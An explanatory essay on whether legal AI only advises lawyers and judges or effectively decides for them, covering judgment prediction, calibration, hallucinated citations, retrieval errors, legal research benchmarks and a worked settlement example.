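# Legal AI as decision support: when language models advise lawyers and judges, and when they decide

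## What does it mean to say that legal AI only advises?

Legal AI is software that finds statutes and earlier cases, estimates how a court will decide, and drafts letters, contracts and court filings. Much of it now runs on language models. Lawyers, judges, arbitrators and court staff use it, and the people who build or defend it usually justify it by saying that the model advises and a person decides.

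Suppose a company has lost a contract dispute at trial and has three weeks to appeal. Its lawyer gives the judgment to a model and asks whether an appeal is worth bringing. The model estimates a 30 percent chance of success and drafts a letter advising the company to accept the loss. The lawyer changes two sentences and signs it. The company follows the advice and lets the deadline pass.

Whether the model only advised here depends on how the lawyer came to sign the letter, which can't be determined from the letter itself. She may have sat through the trial, formed her own view of the judge's mistakes, and found that the estimate roughly matched it, or she may have had forty files open and been just as ready to sign the opposite letter.

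### What the model produces and what the people decide

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, one word or piece of a word at a time. It produces all its output this way, whether it is drafting a letter or giving a percentage.

Predicting outcomes is an older and narrower task. In what researchers call legal judgment prediction, a machine estimates how a court will decide a case, usually from a description of its facts. *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of language technology for law, gives a typical example. The input is a few lines about a man who stole 8,500 yuan in cash and some clothes from a shop in Beijing. The expected output is Article 264 of China's Criminal Law, a charge of theft and six months in prison. Such an answer can be checked against the court's decision, but there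 is no single correct version of a draft letter, which can be persuasive, incomplete or badly sourced, sometimes all at once. A lawyer who asks a language model for a prediction gets a mix of drafted text and forecast, in the form of a sentence containing a number that may or may not be based on a count of past cases.

The people in the story also do different jobs. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lawyer turns the result a client wants into legal claims and owes her central duty to that client. A judge works for the state and owes the public a correct and fair decision. She decides which version of the facts to believe (a jury sometimes does this), applies the law and gives reasons. In common law countries, such as England, the United States and India, her ruling also binds later courts, so she makes law as well as applying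 it. An arbitrator decides disputes much as a judge does, but the parties choose and pay her, and the loser usually has little room to appeal.

"Only advises" sounds more natural in a law office than in a courtroom, because lawyers give advice and, in the appeal example, the client makes the final choice. But lawyers also decide many things themselves, including which claims to bring. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, point out that judges cannot find a breach of a law unless a lawyer has claimed one. If a lawyer drops a claim because a model rated it poorly, no judge will rule on it.

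A practitioner here means anyone who does legal work under professional or judicial duties. In advisory use, the model's output is one input to the practitioner's conclusion, and the practitioner could have reached a different one. In decisive use, the output determines the conclusion, whether or not a person formally approves it. Reliance means acting on the output without having established the point independently. It comes in degrees, and some of it is harmless. Accountability is the duty to explain a result and bear the consequences if it is wrong. "Advisory" and "decisive" describe how a model is used, so the same software can advise one lawyer and make another lawyer's decision.

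### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that legal AI only advises may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that practitioners treat the output as advice. The normative claim is that they ought to treat it that way. The third claim is that whoever signs the result is responsible for it. People easily shift from one claim to another, partly because all three are true in a well-run office, but any of them can be true when the others are false.

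The overworked lawyer in the example ought to treat the estimate as advice but does not, so the normative claim holds for her and the descriptive claim fails. The reverse is also possible. Some US judges receive software scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Suppose every one of them weighs the score carefully and departs from it where the case demands. Valvoda and colleagues, in the ethics statement of their 2022 paper, count the risk assessment of detainees among the unethical uses of legal AI, so on their view even careful advisory use would not make it acceptable. Others might reject the normative claim because they think a model should sometimes do more than advise. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, allow that judgment prediction may be useful in small disputes that would otherwise never reach a court.

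Responsibility is independent of both. A lawyer who signed without thinking is as responsible for the letter as one who thought hard. Courts have relied on this point. In *State v. Loomis*, a US case, the defendant objected unsuccessfully that a proprietary risk tool had played a part in his sentence and that he could not examine its scientific validity. Valvoda and colleagues (2023) report that courts in such cases have been mostly untroubled, reasoning that an identifiable human, the trial judge, remains primarily responsible. A defendant then knows whom to hold accountable but not how much the score influenced the sentence, which was much of what Loomis wanted to know.

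Even when the software really is used only for advice, the person who signs the work is not necessarily liable for the result. The same paper compares legal AI with cars. Manufacturers usually deny liability for a crash when the software merely assists the driver, and accept it when the car drives itself. When a human must be ready to take over, the outcome is uncertain. A legislature could likewise make the vendor bear the cost of a wrong legal forecast, even when lawyers weigh every forecast carefully. Lawmakers and courts decide who pays, and they can do so without knowing how any particular lawyer used the output.

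So the claims need different evidence. Testing the descriptive claim requires watching practitioners at work, whereas reading statutes and rulings can settle the claim about responsibility. Adoption figures help with neither. Valvoda and colleagues cite a finding that 48 percent of UK law firms were using AI in 2018, but that figure counts firms and doesn't measure how much their lawyers checked the output.

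### "Assist, not replace" since 1961

Lawyers were assured that computers would only advise them long before language models existed. In *Jurimetrics*, an address to a committee of the American Bar Association, Loevinger (1961) promised that science would not bring "law machines that give automatic answers". Loevinger, then the US official in charge of antitrust enforcement, expected computers to retrieve the closest precedents and estimate the probability of the result that a client wanted. Science might supply data for social and ethical judgments, he said, "but the judgments will remain with man". He added that a lawyer would have to understand the techniques that produced such a probability to interpret it properly.

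Buchanan and Headrick (1970), in *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, separated the forecast from the recommendation. They thought it premature to state that computers will be aids in legal reasoning, "or even that they should be". They also saw that a system could do harm while remaining an aid. Lawyers might rely too heavily on a limited program and serve their clients worse, and young lawyers might lose the routine work through which they acquire judgment. Buchanan and Headrick also noticed that lawyers usually search the sources to build an acceptable argument for a client's objective, rather than to find a right answer.

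When machine learning reached the field, researchers presented it as an aid to lawyers and judges. *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and Preoţiuc-Pietro, 2016) offered both groups its system as "an assisting tool". The system predicted outcomes in 584 cases with 79 percent accuracy. "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers," Aletras said in the University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *AI Predicts Human Rights Trial Outcomes, According to Penn, UCL, Sheffield Study*. He suggested that the tool could highlight the cases most likely to involve violations. In a court with a backlog, such a list could determine whose application a lawyer or judge reads first, which would make it more than a suggestion for the applicants at the bottom. In 2017, Sulea and colleagues proposed that such systems could serve as "a decision support system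 or at least a sanity check", and *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes* (2022) repeats this description in its review of the field.

Zhong and colleagues state the position most firmly. They say that the goal is to help legal professionals, not replace them, and that everyone should regard a model's results "only as a reference", because otherwise the legal system would stop being reliable. Two sentences later, they suggest that professionals could spend more time on complex cases and leave the simple ones to the model, provided that someone still reviews these for safety. That hardly seems to treat the results only as a reference, since the model decides the simple cases and a person reviews them, and the time for complex cases has to come from spending less on that review.

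By the mid-2020s the reassurance that legal AI only advises had moved into the ethics statement, a short section near the end of a technical paper. These statements are similar, but they don't all promise the same thing. *LegalReasoner* (2025) presents its system as a research tool meant to assist legal professionals, "not as a replacement for human judicial decision-making". *VERDICT* (2026) simulates a panel of judges deliberating. Its ethics statement calls the system an intelligent assistant that provides suggestions, and says human judges should remain "the final safeguard". *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) predicts prosecutors' decisions, and its stated purpose is to help lawyers and suspects anticipate them.

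Other developers say their systems' outputs should not be treated even as advice, so the research literature does not uniformly support the view that legal AI is an adviser. *NyayaRAG* (2025), which predicts Indian judgments, says its outputs should not be treated as legal advice or as determining legal outcomes, and discourages use in live cases without human supervision. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) says its system is intended solely for research, not as legal advice or as a substitute for lawyers or judges. It adds that deployment would need local validation, bias assessment, privacy safeguards and "meaningful human oversight".

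### Help for lawyers that models a judge

The output of Yang and colleagues' system fits poorly with that statement. Given the facts of a criminal case, the model searches statutes, judicial interpretations, sentencing guidelines and precedents, then produces the applicable articles, the charge and the prison term. They write that it must establish the charge before the sentence, "like a judge." In training, an attempt counts as a complete success only if all three elements match what the court decided. The score doesn't measure whether a lawyer who consulted the system would give better advice.

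Two papers from 2023 turned this mismatch into a general criticism. Mahari and colleagues reviewed 171 papers that cite the survey by Zhong and colleagues. Only one law review article had cited the survey. Judgment prediction was the most common aim, with a fifth of the papers, and Mahari and colleagues place it among the applications that fail to aid practitioners. They object partly to the data, because the facts come from published opinions, where judges tell the facts with the outcome already in mind. They also object that researchers usually present the task as modelling the "correct" application of law to facts, which is the judge's job.

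Valvoda and colleagues, in the other 2023 paper, extend the same argument to related tasks. In one competition, a system must recover the citations that the organisers have removed from a judgment. The judge chose those precedents to support her conclusion, so the list probably omits some of the cases on which the losing side relied. A lawyer looks for precedents that favour her client, but the task does not separate helpful precedents from harmful ones. Standard outcome prediction also misses a distinction that lawyers need when deciding what to plead. It labels each law as violated or not violated, and the second label covers both the claims that a lawyer made and lost and the laws that nobody raised. Valvoda and colleagues propose training on lawyers' claims and briefs, so that a model could estimate a client's chances given the arguments her lawyer might make.

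The criticism is sound, but a model of a judge may still be useful to a lawyer. Predicting how judges will rule is part of a lawyer's job, and Mahari and colleagues concede that simulating a particular judge's habits could help a litigant plan. The appeal in the opening example is close to the best case for such a forecast, because the trial judge's findings are written down and the appeal court will normally accept them. But Loevinger estimated, from figures he considered unreliable, that predicting an appeal after trial makes up less than half of one percent of the situations in which lawyers deal with potential lawsuits. Most forecasts are made earlier, before anyone has established the facts.

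The criticism does show that whether a system's output is advice depends little on the system's design and more on who reads it. If the output is "theft, six months", a defence lawyer can treat it as a forecast to argue against, but a judge need only sign it to make it the judgment.

### Why keep the framing, and why distrust it

There is a good case for insisting that the model only advise, beginning with the lawyer's duty to the client. A law firm is liable for malpractice and has to keep its clients, so, as Valvoda and colleagues argue, it can naturally take responsibility when its tools fail. The client has hired someone who owes her loyalty, as a model does not, and whom she can question, dismiss or sue. If the lawyer merely signs off on the model's decision, the client doesn't get the responsible adviser she paid for.

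The model also lacks some facts that matter to the decision. The company that lost at trial may need its opponent as a supplier next year, or may not survive eighteen months of litigation. A witness may have come across far worse in person than in the transcript. Valvoda and colleagues give much weight to such matters, including intent and credibility, which text alone conveys poorly. They also argued in 2023 that models struggled to give reasons for their decisions. That argument is weaker now, since the system of Yang and colleagues writes out legal reasoning at every search step. The point about missing information holds up better, because a model can work only with what it receives, and clients tell their lawyers things that never enter a file.

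The 2022 paper by Valvoda and colleagues makes a more philosophical argument by comparing a breach of law with a tumour. A tumour is either there or not, and a diagnostic program can compete with a doctor at finding it. A breach of law is different, they write, because the legal system is a human construct in which judges can change what counts as the truth. High agreement with past judgments therefore cannot establish that a machine should make the next one. This is a much stronger argument for preserving the judge's role than the lawyer's. A lawyer who forecasts an appeal can be right or wrong about what the appeal court will do, so if a model forecasts it better than she can, the argument gives her no reason to overrule it.

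The main objection to calling legal AI advisory is that a disclaimer does not control how anyone uses an output. A lawyer with forty files sees a percentage and a finished letter, but not the ethics statement in the paper behind the method. The terms are also used loosely. Valvoda and colleagues sort proposals for legal automation into replacement and augmentation, yet their augmentation group includes a plan to replace lower-tier judges, such as those of the English county courts, with software while human judges hear the appeals. For a litigant who cannot afford to appeal, the software has decided the case. Valvoda and colleagues think some hybrid of human and machine is most sensible, but they fear that the human in the loop will overestimate the tools and defer to them, especially when that human is a judge. They offer no experiment in support, though experiments could test this fear.

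## How do models predict and draft, and how good is the advice?

A lawyer or judge who defers to a model can do more harm when the model is wrong more often and when its errors are harder to spot. Forecasts and drafts tend to contain different kinds of errors because systems produce them differently.

### From facts to a forecast

A prediction system takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "violation" or "theft", or a probability for each possible outcome. Developers can train a statistical model on thousands of decided cases to learn which features go with which results. They can also give the facts to a general language model and ask for a probability.

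In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a conventional statistical model to predict how civil cases would end. They gathered 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases in US state and federal courts. The language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who the parties were and which motions were pending. Other software found the earlier cases with the most similar records and calculated how often the plaintiffs had won them. The statistical model then used 98 such features to estimate the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The win rate in similar earlier cases mattered most, which is close to how an experienced litigator assesses a new case.

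In that system the language model is used only for reading, and the probability is based on the outcomes of other cases. A chatbot's estimate of "30 percent" for an appeal may have no such basis. It could still be a good estimate, but confirming that would require comparing many such forecasts with their outcomes.

### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose a model gives 50 claims a 90 percent chance of success and another 50 a 10 percent chance. In the first group 35 claims succeed, and in the second 15 do. If any chance above 50 percent counts as a predicted win, the model predicts 70 of the 100 claims correctly (35 wins and 35 losses), for an accuracy of 70 percent. Its percentages are still badly off, because the claims it rated at 90 percent succeeded only 70 percent of the time.

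A model is calibrated if the chances it gives match how often cases succeed, so that about 70 percent of the cases it rates at 70 percent do succeed. Two models can sort claims into the same two groups, and so be equally accurate, but differ in calibration. If 70 percent of the claims in one group succeed and 30 percent in the other, a model that gives those percentages is calibrated, while one that gives the first group 90 percent is overconfident. The difference matters to a client with a $100,000 claim whose opponent offers $80,000 to settle. Ignoring legal costs and aversion to risk, the client should refuse if the chance of winning is 90 percent, because the claim is then worth $90,000 on average, but accept if it is 70 percent, because the claim is then worth only $70,000.

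Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model that gave all 100 claims a 50 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen winner has a higher score than a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every winner above every loser gives 1. Both of the two-group models above score 0.7.

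Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, measured ranking and calibration for two leading models from the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, gave them the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked how likely it was that the court had found a violation. They scored 0.83 and 0.85 on ranking. A far simpler program that looks only at which words and word pairs occur scored 0.84. The comparison isn't quite even, since the simple program had learned from 9,000 of the same court's cases and the language models saw no examples, but most lawyers would probably have expected a wider gap. On calibration, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 16 points for Claude and 21 for GPT-5.5, which is about as bad as the overconfident model in the example.

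Some of this error may come from the sample. The court had found a violation in about 90 percent of the full test set, but Saka picked 100 cases with a violation and 100 without. A model that gives violations a high probability because this court usually finds them will look overconfident on such a sample, but might be well calibrated on the court's real caseload. The effect can be large. In Saka's other experiments, combining the models' scores with the 90 percent base rate raised the calibration error to about 46 points. A percentage is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases, so a lawyer who handles a different mix can't assume it is reliable for them. The base rate also makes high accuracy figures less impressive, because always answering "violation" would be right in about nine of ten cases from the full set.

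### Facts written after the decision

Saka's cases share a weakness with most research on judgment prediction. The facts come from finished judgments, and, as Mahari and colleagues objected, judges write up the facts with the outcome in mind. A judge who is about to dismiss a claim tends to write that the claimant "failed to" do something. A model that learns to predict outcomes from such phrases won't have them in an undecided case, because no judge has written up the facts yet.

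Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this matters. They collected 33,158 claims from judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Working from short summaries, their best model scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. Two doctoral students who specialised in employment law scored about 0.51 on the same summaries. Watson and colleagues then trained another model only on 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give the outcome away. These were 4 percent of the phrases the best model used, but the new model scored 0.56, still higher than the students.

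When Watson and colleagues deleted the 200 phrases and trained again, the score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that old judgments still contain useful signal once cleaned. That may be right, but the cleaning was rough. A language model chose the phrases, and on a sample of 30, its labels for which phrases were giveaways matched a law professor's only 53 percent of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is close to the ordinary name of a type of claim. The list presumably misses real giveaways as well. Judges also shape the story by leaving facts out, and deleting phrases can't restore those facts.

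The better remedy is to use documents that existed before the decision. Watson and colleagues report that performance fell when Medvedeva and colleagues tried this with the Strasbourg court in 2021, though part of the drop may be because the earlier documents contained less information. Giving a model a search tool can bring the problem back. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to forecast a Social Security disability case as of 4 June 2018. Three of the first four pieces of evidence it gathered were about court events later that year. They also reported that the claimant had lost, but the recorded outcome is that she won, so leaked material can mislead a model as well as inflate its score.

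Lera and colleagues tested their system on later cases than those it was trained on. For each prediction, the system used only what was on file at that point and compared the case only with cases that courts had resolved before that case began. The outcome it rated most likely was correct for 61 percent of documents, against 45 percent for always guessing "settlement". When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a prediction. When it gave the plaintiff a middling chance, it was right about half the time.

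Among cases of similar length, forecasts became no more certain as the record grew. Tort cases were the easiest to predict, while intellectual property, property and business disputes were the hardest, as were cases with a company on either side. In the hardest cases, extra information about the facts, judge and law firms did not improve the forecasts. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law leaves the outcomes of these cases open or whether the parties know things that never enter the record.

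These numbers are modest, and older work under the same limits got similar results. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) reports that a model by Katz and colleagues correctly predicted 70 percent of US Supreme Court outcomes over almost two centuries, using only data from before each decision.

### How a research answer goes wrong

Most legal work requires explaining the law rather than predicting an outcome. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test written by practising US attorneys, includes a sample question about a Virginia haulage company. The company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company, which bought them from the manufacturer. The cooling units fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Under the lease, the payments are "absolute and unconditional". Can the haulage company stop paying,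 and is the finance company responsible for the defects?

A language model can answer from what it learned in training, but legal tools now usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, built an early system of this kind for Polish procurement law. Their software split judgments and commentary into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. It converted the question in the same way, fetched the closest passages along with those that shared its keywords, and gave the model the best of them. In newer systems the model runs the searches itself, reads the results and searches again. On the trailer question, Claude Opus 4.8 used its search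 and reading tools 38 times before it answered.

Errors can begin with the search query. Yang and colleagues found that badly built queries were the main reason their system for Chinese criminal cases failed. In their example, a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" doesn't address what the victim intended when handing over the phone, which determines the charge. If the victim meant only to lend it, the crime is probably theft. They also found that once a model had settled on a charge, its later searches stayed focused on that charge. In the trailer case, a search about refusing to pay for defective goods would probably bring up the law of sales and miss the separate rules on equipment leases.

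Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that even a good query can return a case that closely matches the question's wording but is legally irrelevant because a later court overruled or limited it. To detect this, a system needs each ruling's date, jurisdiction and links to later rulings, but collections of legal texts often lack this information.

When a statute has been amended, models often fail to recognize that the old version still governs a case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether they could identify the version that applied. They scored above 70 percent when it was the new one and below 25 percent when it was the old one, as it often is for events before the change. The models did well when asked about the law directly, and a simple hint about timing improved their answers substantially. The weakness may matter less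 for systems that can search. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average.

When the model then writes a draft, it can cite cases that no search returned. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors from real court filings into five types. The best known is citing a case that does not exist. In the second type, the case name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer in Pennsylvania, for example, cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a reference that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. In the third, the page number is wrong, and in the fourth, the quotation does not appear in the judgment. In the fifth, the case is real but does not support the point. One lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove in a defamation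 claim, but the decision does not contain that rule.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations for the two crudest errors, invented cases and mismatched names. The error rate fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from late 2025. At that rate, a brief with thirty citations would contain about two false ones. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

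A misstated holding is harder to catch than an invented case, because anyone who looks up the citation will find a real case. A public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

An omission is even harder to notice, because every sentence on the page may be true and a memo that leaves out a contrary case reads better than one that addresses it. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, 29.5 percent of answers missed at least one of the points that the attorneys had weighted most heavily. Models gave fully correct answers to only 20 percent of the questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 30 percent of the other questions.

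Models also failed the trailer question in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight verified authorities but missed one required point. Kimi K2.6 made every required point after 174 tool calls but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 searched only the web and never used the case-law database. Five other models got full marks.

### When the right authority is missing

A search for the nearest passages will usually find some, even if none of them answers the question. The model then has to recognise when the authority it needs isn't there. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models do this, using CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. In each passage, the court cites an earlier case and summarises in brackets what that case decided. CaseHOLD hides the summary and offers five candidates: the court's own and four similar-sounding summaries of other cases.

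Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to each question. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Demir then tested six language models. When the correct holding was missing, they picked a wrong one in 38 to 86 percent of items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst.

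Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30 percent of the items that had no correct one. But it answered "none" in 26 percent of the items where the right holding was present, compared with at most 8 percent for any language model. The first mistake can lead a lawyer to make a false citation, while the second leads to unnecessary research, so a model with lower accuracy could be the better research assistant. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong holdings fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, while needless referrals to a person rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

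In a smaller pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from the GPT-6 family, to give a confidence level with each answer. When no correct holding was available, it still picked a holding 60 percent of the time, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91 percent.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to a good research tool in late 2026. Demir used mostly small, inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings, and the models could not run another search when nothing fitted. Demir also created the gap artificially, and no lawyers took the test for comparison. Still, the test isolates a step that every retrieval system has to get right, and even the best language model tested got it wrong more than a third of the time.

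### How good are current models?

The test by Drozdov and colleagues is the most demanding public measure of legal research. Fifteen attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each, and listed every point that a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it makes all of those points and its citations are accurate. Of thirteen models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its answers fully correct. With partial credit, it scored 85 percent. Without search tools, only 8.7 percent of its answers were fully correct, so its performance depended mostly on finding and reading sources rather than on remembered law.

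Newer models do better on the same test. On the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November with 55.8 percent, and three models tied for second at 55.3. These scores appear to come from the 208 questions that Vals AI reserves for ranking. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one question. It took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of the three models tied for second, took five minutes and cost 59 cents.

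Whole documents are harder to get completely right. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published a set of tasks in which a model must produce finished work from a client's files. One task is to read the contracts of a company for sale and report which of them restrict a change of owner. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, first ran these tasks, the best model met every requirement in 14.2 percent of them. Artificial Analysis now ranks Astra for Law 6.2, a legal edition of OpenAI's newest model, first on a revised version whose scores are not directly comparable. It found that the system met every requirement in 20.8 percent of tasks and met 94.4 percent of the individual requirements. Vals AI ran the tasks separately and got a different ranking. On its *HLAB-Vals-1.1 leaderboard*, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3 percent.

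A model can meet over 90 percent of requirements yet complete only about 20 percent of tasks, because a complete report must meet every requirement. If a report has 27 requirements and the model has a 94.4 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.944^27, or about 21 percent. Serious fabrications were rare in this test, at about three per hundred tasks for the leading system. When the model has the client's own documents, it usually seems to fail by leaving things out rather than making them up.

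Nobody has published what a practising lawyer would score on these questions with the same tools and an hour to spend, so it is unclear whether 55.8 percent fully correct is a poor result. The attorneys who graded sample answers agreed with one another on only 83 percent of individual points. A competent lawyer might well fall short of a fully correct answer by leaving out one of the nine or so points that a typical question requires.

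Evidence comparing AI directly with lawyers is limited. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* summarises an earlier Vals report in which three legal research products and ChatGPT answered research questions alongside a group of lawyers. The AI products scored within four points of each other and were at least as accurate as the lawyers. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* adds that key suppliers did not take part. *Judge AI* (2026) notes that the humans in such comparisons are often students or research assistants, and nobody knows how they compare with experienced professionals. In the Employment Tribunal study, for example, the two "experts" were doctoral students working from summaries of about eighty words, which no employment lawyer would accept as a basis for advice.

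Results also go out of date quickly. In 2025, Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement appeals in Poland. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice paper, but none passed the written judgment. This is good evidence about models of that generation but weak evidence about the models a court could use now.

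### Reading a fluent answer or a percentage

A lawyer can tell almost nothing about whether a model has the law right from the quality of its prose, because a model writes true and false statements in the same confident style. Length is a poor guide too. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, the attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra material was headings, background and undisputed points. Better models did tend to write more, but a lawyer can't use that trend to judge a single answer.

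A citation is better evidence of a reliable answer than polished writing is. If the link opens the named case, the lawyer knows that the case exists, but not whether it says what the memo claims, whether a later court has overruled it, or whether a better case points the other way. Given current scores, she can reasonably expect a leading model's research answer to be mostly right. On a hard question, though, the chance that it lacks something an expert would insist on is close to one half, and the answer will rarely show what is missing.

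How much trust a percentage deserves depends on where it came from. A figure from a system with a published record on similar cases deserves some trust, especially near the extremes. A figure in the middle of the range mainly indicates that the case is uncertain, which the lawyer may already know. Her own instinct may be no better, since Lera and colleagues cite research in which lawyers' assessments of their own cases were often poorly calibrated. A figure that a chatbot writes into a letter has no published record behind it, and Demir's pilot shows that a model can state 91 percent confidence in answers that are all wrong. The lawyer with the contract appeal could treat the chatbot's 30 percent as a reason to reread the judgment, but weighing the cost of appealing against 30 percent of the sum at stake would make sense only if someone had first checked a few hundred such estimates against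 actual appeal outcomes.

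## When does a model's advice become the decision?

Whether the practitioner or the model made a decision depends on how the practitioner reached her conclusion. It matters whether she would have concluded something else if the model's output had been different, and whether she had an independent basis for resisting the output, meaning knowledge or reasoning of her own that could have led her to another answer. The accuracy of the advice doesn't show who decided, because a lawyer can follow an excellent forecast blindly or weigh a poor one carefully.

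A model's output is decisive if a lawyer's or judge's conclusion depended on it and she had no basis for judging it herself. Dependence alone isn't enough, because advice is meant to change people's minds. A barrister who drops an argument after a colleague shows her a contrary case still makes her own decision, since she can read the case and judge whether it really is contrary.

In the appeal example, suppose the model had recommended appealing instead. The lawyer who sat through the trial would have noticed that the advice contradicted her own view and reread the judgment, while the lawyer with forty files would have signed anyway.

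To have an independent basis for judging a model's advice, a lawyer has to know something about the case that didn't come from the model. A law degree alone isn't enough, and the model's explanation doesn't count, because different advice would have come with a different explanation. The lawyer also needs the time and freedom to act on what she knows.

The answer also depends on which other outputs one compares with the actual one. The most useful are those the lawyer could easily have received, for instance by wording the question differently or using a rival product. Extreme outputs are less useful, because nearly any lawyer would stop and think if a model gave a hopeless claim a 99 percent chance of success.

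No one can observe what a lawyer would have decided if the model had given different advice, so the evidence about any single case is indirect. A note of her own view, written before she read the model's answer, is good evidence, and much stronger than her later assurance that she would have reached the same conclusion anyway. Over many cases, one can count how often she departs from the model's advice, but a low count is ambiguous because a careful lawyer will usually agree with a good model. Experiments avoid this problem by showing practitioners different advice on the same case.

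### A settlement offer

Suppose a client has a claim worth 100,000 if it succeeds. A trial will cost 30,000, which the client can't recover even by winning, and the other side offers 35,000 to settle. If *p* is the chance of winning, a trial is worth 100,000*p* − 30,000 on average, which equals the offer when *p* is 0.65. A client who cares only about the average result should therefore accept the offer if the chance is below 65 percent and refuse it if the chance is above. Raising the estimate from 60 to 70 percent raises the trial's average value from 30,000 to 40,000, so the client should refuse the offer instead of accepting it.

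Whether the model decides depends on what the lawyer does with its number.

| Lawyer's own estimate | Weight she gives the model | Combined estimate if the model gives 60% | Combined estimate if the model gives 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 60%: accept | 70%: refuse |
| 50% | Half | 55%: accept | 60%: accept |
| 62% | Half | 61%: accept | 66%: refuse |
| 50% | Four fifths | 58%: accept | 66%: refuse |

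The lawyer with no estimate of her own passes on whatever the model returns, so the model decides. The lawyer who starts at 50 percent and gives the model's estimate the same weight as her own recommends accepting either way. Her advice would have changed only if the model's estimate had been above 80 percent. If she starts at 62 percent, her advice does depend on the model's estimate, but this is still advisory use, because she had worked out her own view and the model's estimate made the difference in a close case.

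A lawyer's own estimate doesn't help much if she gives it little weight. If she estimates 50 percent but gives the model's estimate more than three quarters of the weight, her advice again flips between accept and refuse with the model's answer. That weighting might be sensible if the model forecasts far better than she does, but she would then be letting the model decide, with good reason, rather than deciding herself. She must also form her estimate before she sees the model's, or it may simply be a discounted version of the model's.

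Only ten points separate the two recommendations here, less than the average calibration error of either language model in Saka's test. An error in a close case at least costs the client little. If the true chance is 60 percent, refusing the offer costs 5,000 on average. The lawyer with no estimate of her own risks much larger errors, because she would also pass on an estimate of 70 percent when the true chance was 40, and refusing the offer would then cost the client 25,000 on average.

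### How an early stage can fix the result

This calculation depends on the claim being worth 100,000. Suppose the lawyer had asked the model to list the client's losses, and the list left out an item worth 40,000 that would succeed or fail with the rest of the claim. The claim would then be worth 140,000, and the break-even chance would be about 46 percent instead of 65. The careful lawyer, whose own estimate is 50 percent, should now recommend refusing, whichever forecast the model gives. She had a sound basis for resisting the forecast but still gave the wrong advice, because nothing had led her to question the size of the claim.

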